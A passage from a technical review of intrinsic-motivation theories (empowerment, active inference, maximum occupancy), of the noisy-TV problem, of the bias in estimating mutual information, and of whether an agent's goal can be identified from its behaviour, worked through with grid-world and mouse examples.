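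$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a^n)} I(A_t^n ; S_{t+n})$$

Suppose an agent on a grid can move in four directions or stay where it is, and can see its own position. Away from the walls, its five actions lead to five different squares, so its one-step empowerment is $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and have the same effect as staying, so only three results are possible and its empowerment falls to $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits. An agent with a hundred actions that all have the same result has zero empowerment.

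Klyubin and colleagues then put a box on the grid. In the open, an agent can reach 61 squares in five steps, which gives it 5.93 bits of empowerment. A fixed box lowers this to as little as 5.86 bits when the agent is near it. A box that the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent can also choose where the box ends up. But if the agent can't see the box, pushing it adds nothing. Empowerment therefore includes only effects that the agent can both cause and perceive.

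Empowerment also measures what the agent could do rather than what it does. Chen and Prokopenko (2024), in *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality*, emphasise that an empowerment-driven agent moves to wherever its potential influence is greatest but need not use that influence. On this view, people could want money for the choices it gives them even if they never spend it.

Chen and Prokopenko contrast this with **predictive information**, the mutual information between past and future observations. It is high when an agent's observations vary but follow a pattern. It is zero for a blank screen and for tosses of a coin the agent knows to be fair.

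### Expected free energy

Friston's theory of active inference combines curiosity with preferences. The agent has a probability distribution $P(o)$ that makes the observations it prefers more probable, and it chooses the actions with the lowest **expected free energy**. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, sets out the theory's formulas, of which the main one, for a single step, is

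$$G = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(o)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q(s \mid o)\,\|\,Q(s))\big]$$

The first term is the average surprise of the outcomes, judged by the agent's preferences. The second is the expected information gain, where $Q$ stands for the agent's beliefs about a hidden state $s$.

Suppose a mouse's preferences assign a probability of 0.8 to finding cheese. Relative to those preferences, finding cheese carries 0.32 bits of surprise and missing it carries 2.32 bits. The mouse knows one room well and finds cheese there 60% of the time, so that room's expected free energy is 1.12 bits. It has never visited a second room and considers every frequency of cheese there equally likely. Its chance of finding cheese on the first visit is therefore 50%, which gives an average surprise of 1.32 bits, but it also expects to gain 0.28 bits of information. Subtracting that gain leaves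 an expected free energy of 1.04 bits, so the mouse tries the new room even though it is more likely to find cheese in the old one. If it found cheese in the old room 70% of the time, it would choose the old room.

The same quantity also splits into two other parts:

$$G = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(o)\,\|\,P(o)\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[H(P(o \mid s))\big]$$

The first part, risk, is how far the outcomes the agent expects differ from those it prefers. The second, ambiguity, is how unpredictable its observations would be even if it knew the hidden state. For the new room, risk is 0.32 bits and ambiguity is 0.72 bits.

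### Maximum occupancy

*Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) proposes a drive with no preferences and nothing to learn. Under its **maximum occupancy principle** (MOP), an agent tries to follow as wide a variety of future paths (sequences of actions and states) as it can. A path with probability $p$ contributes $-\log p$, so rarer paths count for more and the average contribution is the entropy of the paths. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that, apart from the choice of units, this is the only smooth measure that gives rarer paths more weight and adds up from one step to the next.

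Suppose a mouse comes to a fork. The left branch leads to a chamber with four exits, and the right branch leads to a dead end where it can only stay. If the mouse values only variety in its actions, and values later choices as much as earlier ones, its best policy makes all five paths equally likely. It therefore goes left 80% of the time, and the entropy of its path is $\log_2 5 = 2.32$ bits. If it always went left, or chose between the branches evenly, the entropy would be 2 bits. Ziebart used the same calculation to infer rewards, but here every reward is set to zero.

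The formula has no terms for food or fear, but a MOP agent avoids starvation because a dead agent has only one action left, staying where it is forever. In a simulation with four rooms and food in each, MOP agents visited all the rooms but headed straight for food when their energy was low. A food-seeking agent that made enough random moves to have the same lifespan spent most of its time near one food source. In another simulation, a MOP mouse led a cat around an obstacle to reach the food behind it, going clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. An agent rewarded for staying alive went clockwise 90% of the time.

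On this view, food is only a means of staying active. If a researcher observed a MOP agent only when it was hungry and used MEG to score its behaviour, they would probably conclude that food was its goal.

### The noisy TV

A television that shows random static is never predictable, however long an agent watches it. If unpredictability is what the agent seeks, it may never stop watching. The tosses of the fair coin pose the same problem on a smaller scale. The table assumes that the agent only watches, and that half of the first hundred tosses are heads:

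| Drive | First toss | After 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Expected information gain | 0.28 bits | 0.007 bits |
| Novelty of heads or tails | 1 | 0.14 |
| Empowerment | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Expected free energy, if the agent is indifferent between heads and tails (lower is better) | 0.72 bits | 0.99 bits |
| MOP, counting only actions | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| MOP, counting actions and states equally | 1 bit | 1 bit |

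An agent that seeks surprise does not lose interest in randomness as it gains experience. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* points out that even with a perfect model of its world, such an agent would have an expected reward equal to the entropy of what happens next, so it would go wherever that entropy is highest. The researchers tested this by adding to a maze a television whose channel the agent could change at random. The television greatly slowed learning, although with enough time some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

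*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) describes a harsher test on a 30-by-30 grid. Half of the grid was predictable, while each square in the other half showed a new random pattern of 200 zeros and ones on every visit. After 35,000 steps, agents rewarded for raw prediction error still had an average error of 7.11 on the predictable half, about the same as the 7.07 that even a perfect model would have on the random half.

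One attempted solution is to reward the agent only for errors in predicting things it can affect. This works for a television that changes by itself, but *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* reports that it fails if the agent has a remote control. Each press affects the screen, but the agent still can't predict what it will see.

Learning progress and information gain avoid the trap only if the agent's beliefs allow it to recognise noise. The agent with the coin could do so because a fair coin was among the possibilities it considered. If it believed instead that each toss used a new coin with its own unknown bias, it would expect every toss, for ever, to give it 0.28 bits of information about a coin it would never see again. Moreno-Bote and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a person keeps watching static because they don't know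 that it contains no hidden messages.

Novelty seeking fails in a different way. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes a drive that would let an agent ignore a television switching at random between a few preset images, but could trap it forever in front of one that never stopped showing new ones. A novelty seeker would behave the same way, because it would soon become familiar with the preset images but would never run out of new ones.

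Noise doesn't increase an agent's empowerment unless the agent has some control over it. A remote control with one button, which changes the picture at random, gives the agent at most 1 bit of empowerment, because the agent can only choose whether to press it. A remote that reliably selects any of a hundred channels gives $\log_2 100 \approx 6.64$ bits, even if the agent learns nothing from any of them.

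Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested when MOP agents are drawn to noise by making one of four rooms noisy, so that any action there moved the agent to a random neighbouring square. Agents spent more time in the noisy room the more weight they gave to the variety of states. Agents that cared more about the distant future spent less time there, because they couldn't reliably get food while moving at random.

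### One equation for several theories

Moreno-Bote and colleagues propose that most of these drives are variants of one objective, which is to maximise the entropy of future paths of actions and states. The value of being in state $s$ under policy $\pi$ is

$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Big( H(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)) + \alpha\, H(p(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)) \Big) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s \right]$$

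The first entropy measures how varied the agent's actions are in its current state. The second measures how unpredictable the next state is once the agent has acted. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and below 1, sets how much the future counts. The agent seeks unpredictable results if the weight $\alpha$ is positive, avoids them if $\alpha$ is negative, and considers only the variety of its actions if $\alpha$ is zero.

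MOP is exactly this equation. Moreno-Bote and colleagues call $\alpha = 1$ the natural choice, but $\alpha = 0$ is common in simulations.

The equation also covers Friston's free energy principle, the basis of active inference, once it has an extra term. In the version that Moreno-Bote and colleagues use, an agent minimises the divergence between the states that occur and a target distribution $q$. This divergence is

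$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = -H(p) - \mathbb{E}[\log q]$$

Minimising it therefore means maximising the entropy of states plus a reward of $\log q$. To get this from their equation, they add the reward $\alpha \log q$ and make $\alpha$ so large that the entropy of actions no longer matters. The derivation holds in that limit, but the target distribution has to be specified separately, so entropy alone does not produce the agent's preferences.

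Moreno-Bote and colleagues claim only that their equation approximates empowerment when $\alpha$ is below zero. An agent with $\alpha = -1$ seeks varied actions with predictable results, which sounds like control. In the open grid, both measures give 2.32 bits for one step, but they differ when several actions have the same effect. An agent with a hundred buttons that all do nothing has no empowerment, but the equation gives it 6.64 bits because it can vary its presses freely and always predict the result.

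The reduction for information gain is also approximate. It treats the agent's beliefs as the state and makes $\alpha$ much larger than 1, so the agent seeks unpredictable changes of belief. The entropy of these changes depends on how probable each new belief is, but not on how different the beliefs are. After a hundred tosses of the fair coin, half of them heads, the next toss will move the agent to one of two new beliefs with equal probability, so the entropy of the change is 1 bit. But both new beliefs are almost the same as the old one, so the actual information gain is 0.007 bits. An agent that followed the approximation would therefore keep watching the noisy TV after an agent seeking actual information gain had stopped.

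The equation is useful for comparing the theories, but it doesn't show that they describe the same motive. An agent with a negative $\alpha$ avoids the unpredictability that an agent with a large positive $\alpha$ seeks.

### Why entropy adds up over time

Moreno-Bote and colleagues prefer entropy to mutual information partly because entropy is additive. The entropy of a path of two steps is the entropy of the first step plus the average entropy of the second, given where the first one led:

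$$H(X_1, X_2) = H(X_1) + H(X_2 \mid X_1)$$

In the environments they consider, the next step depends only on the present state and action, so an agent doesn't need to remember how it got there. It can work out the value of each state from the values of the states that might follow, using a recursion called a Bellman equation. It also doesn't need to decide in advance how far ahead to look.

Empowerment has no such recursion, as the open grid shows. Two steps allow $5 \times 5 = 25$ sequences of actions, with an entropy of $2.32 + 2.32 = 4.64$ bits. But some sequences end on the same square, as left then right and right then left do, so the 25 sequences lead to only 13 squares. Two-step empowerment is therefore $\log_2 13 = 3.70$ bits, less than twice the one-step figure.

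Mutual information is generally not additive, even if the agent observes the whole path rather than just the last square. It equals the entropy of the actions plus the entropy of the states, minus their joint entropy. The joint entropy splits into a separate term for each step, but the entropy of the actions usually doesn't. An observer who sees only the agent's actions has to infer its position from all of them, so the latest action is not enough to predict the next one.

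Moreno-Bote and colleagues also describe additivity as a form of rationality, because it treats all moments alike. This claim seems too strong. Additivity makes an objective easier to maximise, and empowerment becomes very hard to compute over many steps, but an animal might still seek control and estimate it roughly.

### Entropy under constraints

Kiefer, who favours active inference, reaches a similar unification from the other side of the debate. He argues that empowerment, active inference and MOP all maximise entropy, but under different constraints. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* had already shown how to combine the inference part of Friston's theory with other intrinsic motivations.

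For empowerment, he writes the mutual information between actions and observations as $H(A) - H(A \mid O)$. An empowered agent varies its actions as much as possible while keeping each action identifiable from the resulting observation. The hundred useless buttons give no empowerment because the observation doesn't reveal which one the agent pressed.

Kiefer notes that in active inference, expected free energy without preferences reduces to information gain. Following a later version of the theory, he then adds the entropy of the agent's policies, and he cites a proof that the result is empowerment constrained by risk. He also uses this addition to answer Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, who had proved that an agent minimising expected free energy behaves deterministically. The added term rewards variety in the agent's choice of policy, so the agent need not behave that way.

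Kiefer argues that MOP has a hidden constraint, although it appears to have none. The simulations assume that a dead agent stays in a single state for ever, with zero entropy. But when an agent physically dies, the boundary between its body and surroundings breaks down, and its matter becomes more disordered. Kiefer concludes that if agents simply sought entropy, they ought to find death attractive. They avoid it only because the modeller has separated the agent from the environment it acts on and has assumed that the agent must continue to exist.

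A defender of MOP could reply that with $\alpha = 0$ only the variety of actions counts, and a decaying body performs no actions. This answers the point about physical disorder, but it relies on the division between actions and everything else, which is the constraint Kiefer says is hidden. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote (2026), in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, largely accept his description. They agree that the survival constraint is an explicit preference in active inference, while in MOP it follows from how death is modeled.

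Kiefer also complained that earlier comparisons were unfair to active inference, because the agents could see everything and had no uncertainty to resolve. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote addressed this by putting agents on a 5 by 5 grid with food sources in two opposite corners, where an agent could tell whether a source had food only by going there. An active inference agent that always took the best action settled beside one source and lived a long time. An empowerment agent also stayed near one source, but it looked only five steps ahead and the other source was eight steps away, so we can conclude little from this experiment about empowerment agents that look further ahead. MOP agents travelled between the two sources.

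Mylonas and Moreno-Bote then made the active inference agent's choices more random, until it varied its actions about as much as the MOP agent and lived about as long. It still made only 3.8 trips between the food sources per thousand steps, compared with 13.3 for the MOP agent. So the two theories predict different behaviour even for agents whose individual moves are about equally unpredictable. The size of the difference may be specific to this grid, where only the food sources were uncertain. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote expect active inference agents to explore more widely in a world with more to learn about.

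### The grand roulette

Moreno-Bote and colleagues list paradoxes for some of the theories, including the noisy TV for information seekers and a dark room for agents that minimise free energy. The paradox for MOP is a grand roulette, a wheel with a vast number of possible bets. Every bet is a different action and every spin leads somewhere new, so a gambler who wants to maximise the entropy of future paths will play for ever.

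With a thousand possible bets, each spin offers about 10 bits of action entropy ($\log_2 1000$), compared with 2.32 bits for a step on the open grid. Setting $\alpha$ to zero removes the appeal of the wheel's randomness, but this doesn't help because the gambler is still attracted by the number of bets.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues reply only that such paradoxes caricature the theories but show how they differ. The noisy room example suggests a better answer, that a far-sighted gambler would leave before running out of money for food. But leaving for that reason only interrupts the gambling. If the casino also served free meals, a MOP agent would have little reason to go home, whereas most people would eventually get bored.

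Someone could also object that a thousand bets are not a thousand different actions, since the gambler makes nearly the same movement each time. If they all count as one action, the choice between betting and leaving is worth at most 1 bit and roulette loses its appeal. But the modeller has to decide which actions count as different, since the equation does not determine this. In this case, that decision determines whether the agent wants to gamble.

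## How reliably can these quantities be estimated?

Every calculation so far used probabilities we chose, such as the mouse's 80% success rate. A real experimenter has to estimate them from a record of what an animal did. Errors in the resulting estimates of mutual information tend to go in one direction.

Suppose a mouse ignores the cheese and moves left or right at random, so the true mutual information between the cheese's position and the mouse's move is zero. An experimenter watches four trials, two with the cheese on each side. In one record out of eight, the mouse always moves towards the cheese or always moves away from it, and the raw frequencies give an estimate of 1 bit. In half of all records, it makes the same move three times out of four, which gives 0.31 bits. The remaining records give zero. The average estimate is 0.28 bits, the same as the true value for a mouse that finds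 the cheese 80% of the time.

Chance errors bias estimates of mutual information upward because mutual information can't be negative, so the errors don't cancel out. *Information-theoretic analysis of realistic odor plumes* explains the bias in another way. Small samples miss rare outcomes, which makes both the overall entropy and the conditional entropy look too low. Each conditional distribution is estimated from only part of the data, so the conditional entropy is underestimated more, and the difference between the two, which is the mutual information, comes out too high.

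If every combination of attribute level and action is possible, the average error is approximately

$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{(R-1)(C-1)}{2N \ln 2} \text{ bits}$$

where $R$ is the number of levels of the attribute (the rows of a table), $C$ is the number of actions (the columns) and $N$ is the number of recorded choices. This is the first term of a series in $1/N$, of the kind that Treves and Panzeri, in *The Upward Bias in Measures of Information Derived from Limited Data Samples*, calculated for recordings of neurons.

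Suppose a researcher rates an animal's hunger on a ten-point scale and records which of four actions it takes. With 100 choices, the bias is $27/138.6 = 0.19$ bits even if hunger has no effect on its choices, not far below the mouse's real 0.28 bits. The next term in the series adds about 0.02 bits if all the levels and actions are equally common. With 1,000 choices, the bias falls to 0.02 bits.

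This matters most for the view that ranks motives by their scores. If the researcher had rated hunger only as high or low, the bias at 100 choices would have been 0.02 bits instead of 0.19. A ranking of raw scores therefore favours motives she measured on finer scales. The scores also vary by chance around their average. About one in twenty irrelevant ten-level attributes would score above 0.29 bits, so a researcher who tried twenty would more likely than not find one that outscored the cheese.

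### Corrections and shuffling

The **Miller-Madow correction** adds $(K-1)/(2N \ln 2)$ bits to each raw entropy, where $K$ is the number of different outcomes in the record. Mutual information is the entropy of the attribute plus the entropy of the action, minus their joint entropy. If all 40 combinations of hunger and action occur, the three corrections therefore add up to $(9 + 3 - 39)/138.6 = -0.19$ bits, which removes the first-order bias exactly.

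With only 100 choices, about three of the 40 combinations would probably never occur, and the correction would shrink to 0.17 bits. The opposite mistake is to assume that all 40 are possible when the animal would never take some actions at some levels of hunger. *Analytical estimates of limited sampling biases in different information measures* (Panzeri and Treves, 1996) derives the leading correction terms for several ways of grouping the data. *A toolbox for the fast information analysis of multiple-site LFP, EEG* (Magri, Whittingstall and colleagues, 2009) describes software with a version of this method that estimates how many responses are possible.

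Another approach is to measure the bias from the data. In **quadratic extrapolation**, the researcher recomputes the score on random halves and quarters of the record, fits a curve to the scores as a function of $1/N$, and extends the curve to an infinite sample.

She can also shuffle the record, pairing each choice with the hunger rating from a randomly chosen trial. This destroys any real connection, so any remaining score is due to chance. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* shuffled its data 100 times for each neuron. It took the average shuffled score as the bias and counted a neuron as informative only if its real score exceeded every shuffled score.

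Ordinary shuffling assumes that the order of the trials doesn't matter. Suppose a mouse happens to go left all morning and right all afternoon while the room slowly warms up. Temperature will predict its moves almost perfectly, and shuffling single trials will make a coincidence seem very unlikely. But the mouse changed direction only once, so the record amounts to far fewer than 100 independent choices. A better test shifts the whole series of moves in time relative to the temperatures, which keeps the runs of left and right moves intact.

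In simulations reported in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026) found that shuffling usually corrects slightly too much for sampling bias, because the bias is larger when there is less information and shuffled data contain none. Extrapolation usually corrects slightly too little, so the two results roughly bracket the true value. A weighted combination of the two worked best. With 512 samples, it gave accurate results for variables with up to six levels each, whereas raw frequencies were accurate only for variables with two levels.

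They also found that the bias is much worse for synergy, the information that two variables provide only in combination, than for redundancy. For two attributes with $R$ levels each, the bias in synergy grows with $R^2$, while the bias in redundancy grows at most with $R$. In some of their simulations, redundancy was larger than synergy, but small samples made synergy look larger. A naturalist with a short record could therefore wrongly conclude that thirst and rivals act together, as they do in the waterhole example. Lorenz and colleagues suggest having more than four samples for every combination of the two attributes and the outcome, which is more than 1,600 choices for two ten-level attributes and four actions.

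### Nearest neighbours and neural networks

Counting doesn't work for continuous measurements such as running speed, because no two values are exactly the same. Grouping the values into levels brings back the problems above. **Nearest-neighbour estimators** instead use how closely the data points cluster.

Suppose an experimenter has recorded a mouse's distance from the cheese and its speed on 1,000 trials. She picks one trial and finds that five others resemble it in both respects. In all, 50 trials have a similar distance and 50 have a similar speed. If distance and speed were unrelated, about $1000 \times 0.05 \times 0.05 = 2.5$ trials should match on both. The actual count is twice that, so this trial contributes about $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit to the estimate. The widely used KSG estimator averages this kind of comparison over all trials, with a small adjustment to the logarithm for low counts.

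The method needs trials that resemble each other, which are hard to find when each trial consists of many measurements. If an accurate estimate requires distinguishing ten values of each measurement, two measurements have 100 possible combinations and ten have 10 billion. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman, 2025) puts the practical limit of traditional methods at around ten dimensions in total.

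For video or the activity of many neurons, researchers often train a neural network called a critic to distinguish real pairs of situation and action from pairs matched at random. If the critic gives each pair a score $T(s,d)$, then

$$I(S;D) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[T] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{random}}\big[e^{T}\big]$$

in nats. This is a **variational lower bound**, and training adjusts the critic to raise it. For the 80% mouse, the best critic gives $\ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47$ to a move towards the cheese and $\ln(0.2/0.5) = -0.92$ to a move away. The bound is then 0.19 nats, or 0.28 bits, which is exactly right. A poorly trained critic that gives these moves only $0.2$ and $-0.2$ would yield 0.14 bits.

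The inequality is guaranteed only for true averages. A critic that has memorised its training examples can produce a "lower bound" far above the truth. Abdelaleem and colleagues therefore test the critic on separate data during training and stop where its score on those data is highest. Another common method, InfoNCE, trains the critic to pick the real partner from a batch of examples. It is more stable, but its estimate can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size, which is 7 bits for a batch of 128.

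### What a sample can certify

McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit that applies to every method, including those nobody has invented yet. Consider any procedure that turns $N$ independent samples into a number $B$ and guarantees, whatever the distribution of the data, that the true mutual information is at least $B$ with 99% confidence. If $N$ is at least 50, then with a probability of at least 96%

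$$B \le 2 \ln N + 5 \text{ nats}$$

For 100 samples the limit is 14.2 nats, or about 20 bits. A million samples raise it only to about 47 bits.

A sample gives little information about possibilities too rare to recur in it. Suppose 100 observations are all different. They could have come from a source with a million equally likely states, whose entropy is about 20 bits, or from one with a billion billion, whose entropy is about 60 bits. Either would almost always produce 100 different observations. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable, so nobody can certify a large value from this sample.

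This limit has no practical effect for a mouse choosing between two directions, since its choice carries at most 1 bit. It matters for long sequences of actions and for detailed observations such as images. The limit applies to guarantees that hold for every possible distribution. An estimate can still be accurate if the data have a simple structure, but the researcher then has to assume that they do. McAllester and Stratos proposed estimating the two entropies separately and subtracting, which gives no guarantee but did better than the variational bounds in their tests.

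### How the estimators compare

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared nearest-neighbour, variational and generative estimators on data with known mutual information. Generative estimators train a model of how the data are distributed. No type was best in every case. In one to three dimensions, nearest-neighbour methods were more accurate than variational ones, especially when mutual information was high, and needed less computation. Variational methods worked with as few as 500 samples when the true value was low, but failed when it was high. Generative methods handled high values and many dimensions best, but they needed the most data and tended to overestimate without it.

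More data did not always make the estimates accurate. In tests with true values from 0 to 10, the average error of one InfoNCE network fell from 3.07 with 100 samples to 1.20 with 1,000, but only to 1.07 with 10,000. *InfoBridge (2025)* reports that three variational methods also failed on true values from 10 to 80, even with 100,000 training samples. That paper proposes a rival method, so its tests may have favored that method, but McAllester and Stratos's result would lead us to expect the failure.

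Abdelaleem and colleagues found that how many numbers make up each side matters less than how many underlying factors connect the two sides. In one test, each side consisted of 500 numbers, but only ten hidden factors linked them, and 256 samples were enough to recover the true value of 4 bits. When 500 weak factors produced the same 4 bits, even about 100,000 samples were not enough. The first result is encouraging if an animal responds to a few features of a complicated scene, but a researcher can't assume that it does.

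### Computing empowerment

Empowerment is the largest mutual information an agent could create between its actions and its later observations, so computing it requires searching over the probability distributions the agent could use to choose its actions. The **Blahut-Arimoto algorithm**, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972, can do this search for small cases. It needs the probability $p(s' \mid a)$ of each result $s'$ after each action $a$.

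The algorithm starts by making all actions equally likely and computes how often each result would occur overall, $q(s')$. It then measures how distinctive each action is, as the divergence between that action's results and the overall ones:

$$D_a = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s' \mid a)\,\|\,q(s')\big)$$

Next, it multiplies each action's probability by $2^{D_a}$, rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1, and repeats. This shifts probability from interchangeable actions to distinctive ones. The true empowerment lies between $\log_2 \sum_a p(a)\,2^{D_a}$ and the largest $D_a$, so the algorithm can stop when these bounds are close enough.

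An agent in the corner of a grid has five actions, three of which leave it where it is. If it takes each action a fifth of the time, it stays put 60% of the time, and its actions and their results share 1.37 bits of information. Each of the two moves has $D_a = \log_2 5 = 2.32$, and each of the three idle actions has $D_a = \log_2(5/3) = 0.74$. After one update, each move has a probability of 1/3, and the idle actions share the remaining third. All three results are now equally likely, both limits equal 1.58 bits, and the algorithm stops at the correct value.

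This search always approaches the best answer, but the number of action sequences grows quickly with the number of steps. Five actions over ten steps make 9.8 million sequences. If nothing happens by chance, the search is unnecessary, because empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of different results. Klyubin and colleagues used this shortcut to map a 10-by-10 maze, where ten-step empowerment ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits depending on the starting square.

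An agent that has to learn the probabilities from experience also faces the sampling bias. Suppose it has a hundred buttons that do nothing, and a screen shows one of two pictures at random after each press. If the agent presses each button once, it will estimate that each button always produces the picture that followed it. As long as both pictures have appeared, the estimated empowerment is 1 bit, although the true value is zero.

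For large problems, researchers use another variational bound. They train a network $q(a \mid s')$ to work out from the result which action the agent took:

$$I(A;S') \ge H(A) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(a \mid s')\big]$$

They then adjust both the network and the mix of actions to raise the right-hand side. For a given mix, the right-hand side falls short of the left by the average divergence between the network's guesses and the best possible ones. This divergence usually can't be calculated.

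Comparing states is risky when the shortfall is unknown. On open ground, the grid agent's true empowerment is 2.32 bits, more than the 1.58 bits in the corner. Suppose the network identifies results perfectly in the corner, but on open ground it gives the right action a probability of only 0.5. The bound for open ground is then $2.32 - 1 = 1.32$ bits, and an agent that relied on these figures would move into the corner. The network will often do worst in places the agent has rarely visited, so an agent seeking empowerment could appear to prefer familiar places. To show that one state has more empowerment than another, a researcher would need a lower bound for the first that exceeds an upper bound for the second.

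### The practical demands of MEG

MEG scores a policy by how much better a goal predicts it than chance does. For a single choice between left and right, the calculation takes one line. For longer tasks, MacDermott and colleagues stress that a record of behaviour is not enough. The researcher also has to run other policies in the same environment to find out what an agent with the supposed goal would have done and how successful it would have been.

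These quantities are easy to estimate in a computer game. For a wild animal or a person, the researcher would have to build a simulation, and its errors would affect the score. For example, if a mouse avoids a shortcut to cheese because the route smells of cat, and the simulation contains no cat, the mouse will seem less interested in cheese than it is.

The agent's own policy may also have to be estimated from a limited record. MacDermott and colleagues note that an average over recorded behaviour can replace the exact policy, and they call the result an unbiased estimate. It is unbiased if the model is fixed in advance, but fitting the rationality parameter $\beta$ to the same record makes the score slightly too high. A mouse that moves at random should score zero, but with 100 recorded moves it would average about 0.007 bits. The error is tiny with one adjustable number, but could be large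 when a neural network represents the goal. Fitting the goal to one part of the record and scoring it on another avoids this bias.

When the goal is unknown, the estimate can also be too low because the search may miss the best goal, as it probably did in CliffWorld. Repeating the search from different starting points helps, but the result is still only a lower bound. If one agent scores 2 bits and another scores 3, the search may simply have worked better for the second.

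Each adjustment of $\beta$ or the goal requires computing the value of every action in every state. Adding 20 on-off switches to CliffWorld's 40 squares would create about 42 million states. MacDermott and colleagues suggest estimating the values from samples in such cases, but the result is only approximately a lower bound.

### Testing the method on known motives

A researcher can check her whole procedure by **model recovery**. She simulates agents with each drive she is considering, in the same task and for the same number of trials as the real subjects. She then analyses the simulated records as if she didn't know which drive produced them, and counts how often the procedure picks the right drive.

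One kind of mouse follows the smell of the cheese, and another follows a click that comes from the cheese's side 90% of the time. Each goes towards its cue 80% of the time. The two kinds favour different sides only when the click comes from the wrong side, which happens about twice in 20 trials. In 12% of 20-trial experiments it never happens, and the researcher can only guess. Overall, a researcher who picks the kind that better fits the mouse's choices is right about 80% of the time with 20 trials, and about 98% of the time with 100.

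Even with an 80% recovery rate, most of the labels for a rare motive can be wrong. If nine mice in ten follow smell, then after 20 trials only about 31% of the mice that the procedure labels as click-followers really are. The rest are smell-followers whose choices looked like click-following by chance.

The same test can show that an experiment is too short to separate information-based drives. For example, an agent that seeks surprise and one that seeks information gain behave differently only after they have seen enough tosses of a fair coin. Before recruiting anyone, a researcher could use simulations to work out how many tosses she needs.

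The simulated agents should also vary in how consistently they act, because a procedure that works for agents that nearly always follow their drive may fail for the noisier behaviour of real animals. The simulation can usefully include some agents whose drive is not on the list, such as a mouse that turns left out of habit, because a procedure that only compares candidates will always select one of them, even if none is correct. Even perfect recovery shows only that the method can distinguish the simulated drives. Some drives produce identical behaviour in a given task, and more trials of that task cannot distinguish them.

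### When to believe an estimate

Suppose a study reports that hunger, measured on a ten-point scale, carries 0.25 bits of information about which of four actions an animal takes. With 100 choices, correcting the first-order bias leaves about 0.06 bits, and roughly one irrelevant attribute in seven would have scored as high as hunger did. With 1,000 choices, the corrected figure is 0.23 bits, and an irrelevant attribute would almost never score as high.

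The study would be more convincing if its author had chosen the scale and the list of attributes before looking at the results, and if the score were higher than those from shuffled records that preserved the animal's runs of similar behaviour. She should also test the estimator on simulated records of the same size, including some where the true value is zero. If the estimate is a lower bound, she needs some idea of how far it lies below the true value.

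The score should also stabilize as the sample grows. Abdelaleem and colleagues recommend computing it on progressively smaller parts of the data and extrapolating to an infinite sample, with an error range. They advise researchers to report that the estimation failed if the results don't follow a roughly straight line.

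## Can behaviour show which goal an agent has?

Different goals can produce exactly the same behaviour, so an experimenter with unlimited trials who knew the exact probability of everything a mouse does might still be unable to say what the mouse wants. A goal is **identifiable** only if unlimited data could single it out.

### Different rewards, same behaviour

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described how different rewards can fit the same behaviour, in one of the first papers on inverse reinforcement learning. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, but less trivial rewards can also be impossible to tell apart.

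Suppose a mouse starts at a junction with two doors. One leads to an empty corner, where the trial ends. The other leads to a hall, and the only way on from the hall is to some cheese, where the trial also ends. Two mice value these places differently:

| | Hall | Cheese | Corner | Total for going through the hall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse that likes cheese | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mouse that likes the hall and dislikes cheese | 5 | −4 | 0 | 1 |

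Both mice get 1 for going through the hall and 0 for going to the corner, so both choose the hall. If they choose by the softmax rule with $\beta = 1$, each takes the hall 73% of the time. MEG also gives both rewards the same score, because any given policy earns the same total under both.

A general recipe for such rewards is **potential-based shaping**. Give each situation $s$ any number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

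$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. In the example, $\gamma$ is 1 and the hall has a potential of 5, while everywhere else has a potential of 0. Entering the hall therefore adds 5 and leaving it subtracts 5. These changes cancel over the whole journey, so the best policy stays the same.

Changing the environment can show which mouse is which. If the experimenter closes the hall and opens a door straight to the cheese, the mouse that likes cheese will use it, and the other mouse will go to the corner. But suppose the second mouse's rewards come from its movements, so that it enjoys entering the hall and equally dislikes leaving it. It would then take the direct door too. The experimenter could still tell the two apart by ending the trial in the hall, which would attract this mouse but offer nothing to the one that wants cheese.

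Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, report a result by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh. An observer who sees optimal behaviour in environments that cover every possible way for actions to lead to outcomes can work out the agent's reward, except for its unit and zero point. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, list the assumptions behind this result. The agent must see its whole environment, maximise its utility perfectly and generalise perfectly to new environments, and the observer must be free to design those environments. Arghal, Chen and colleagues think language models are unlikely to meet these conditions.

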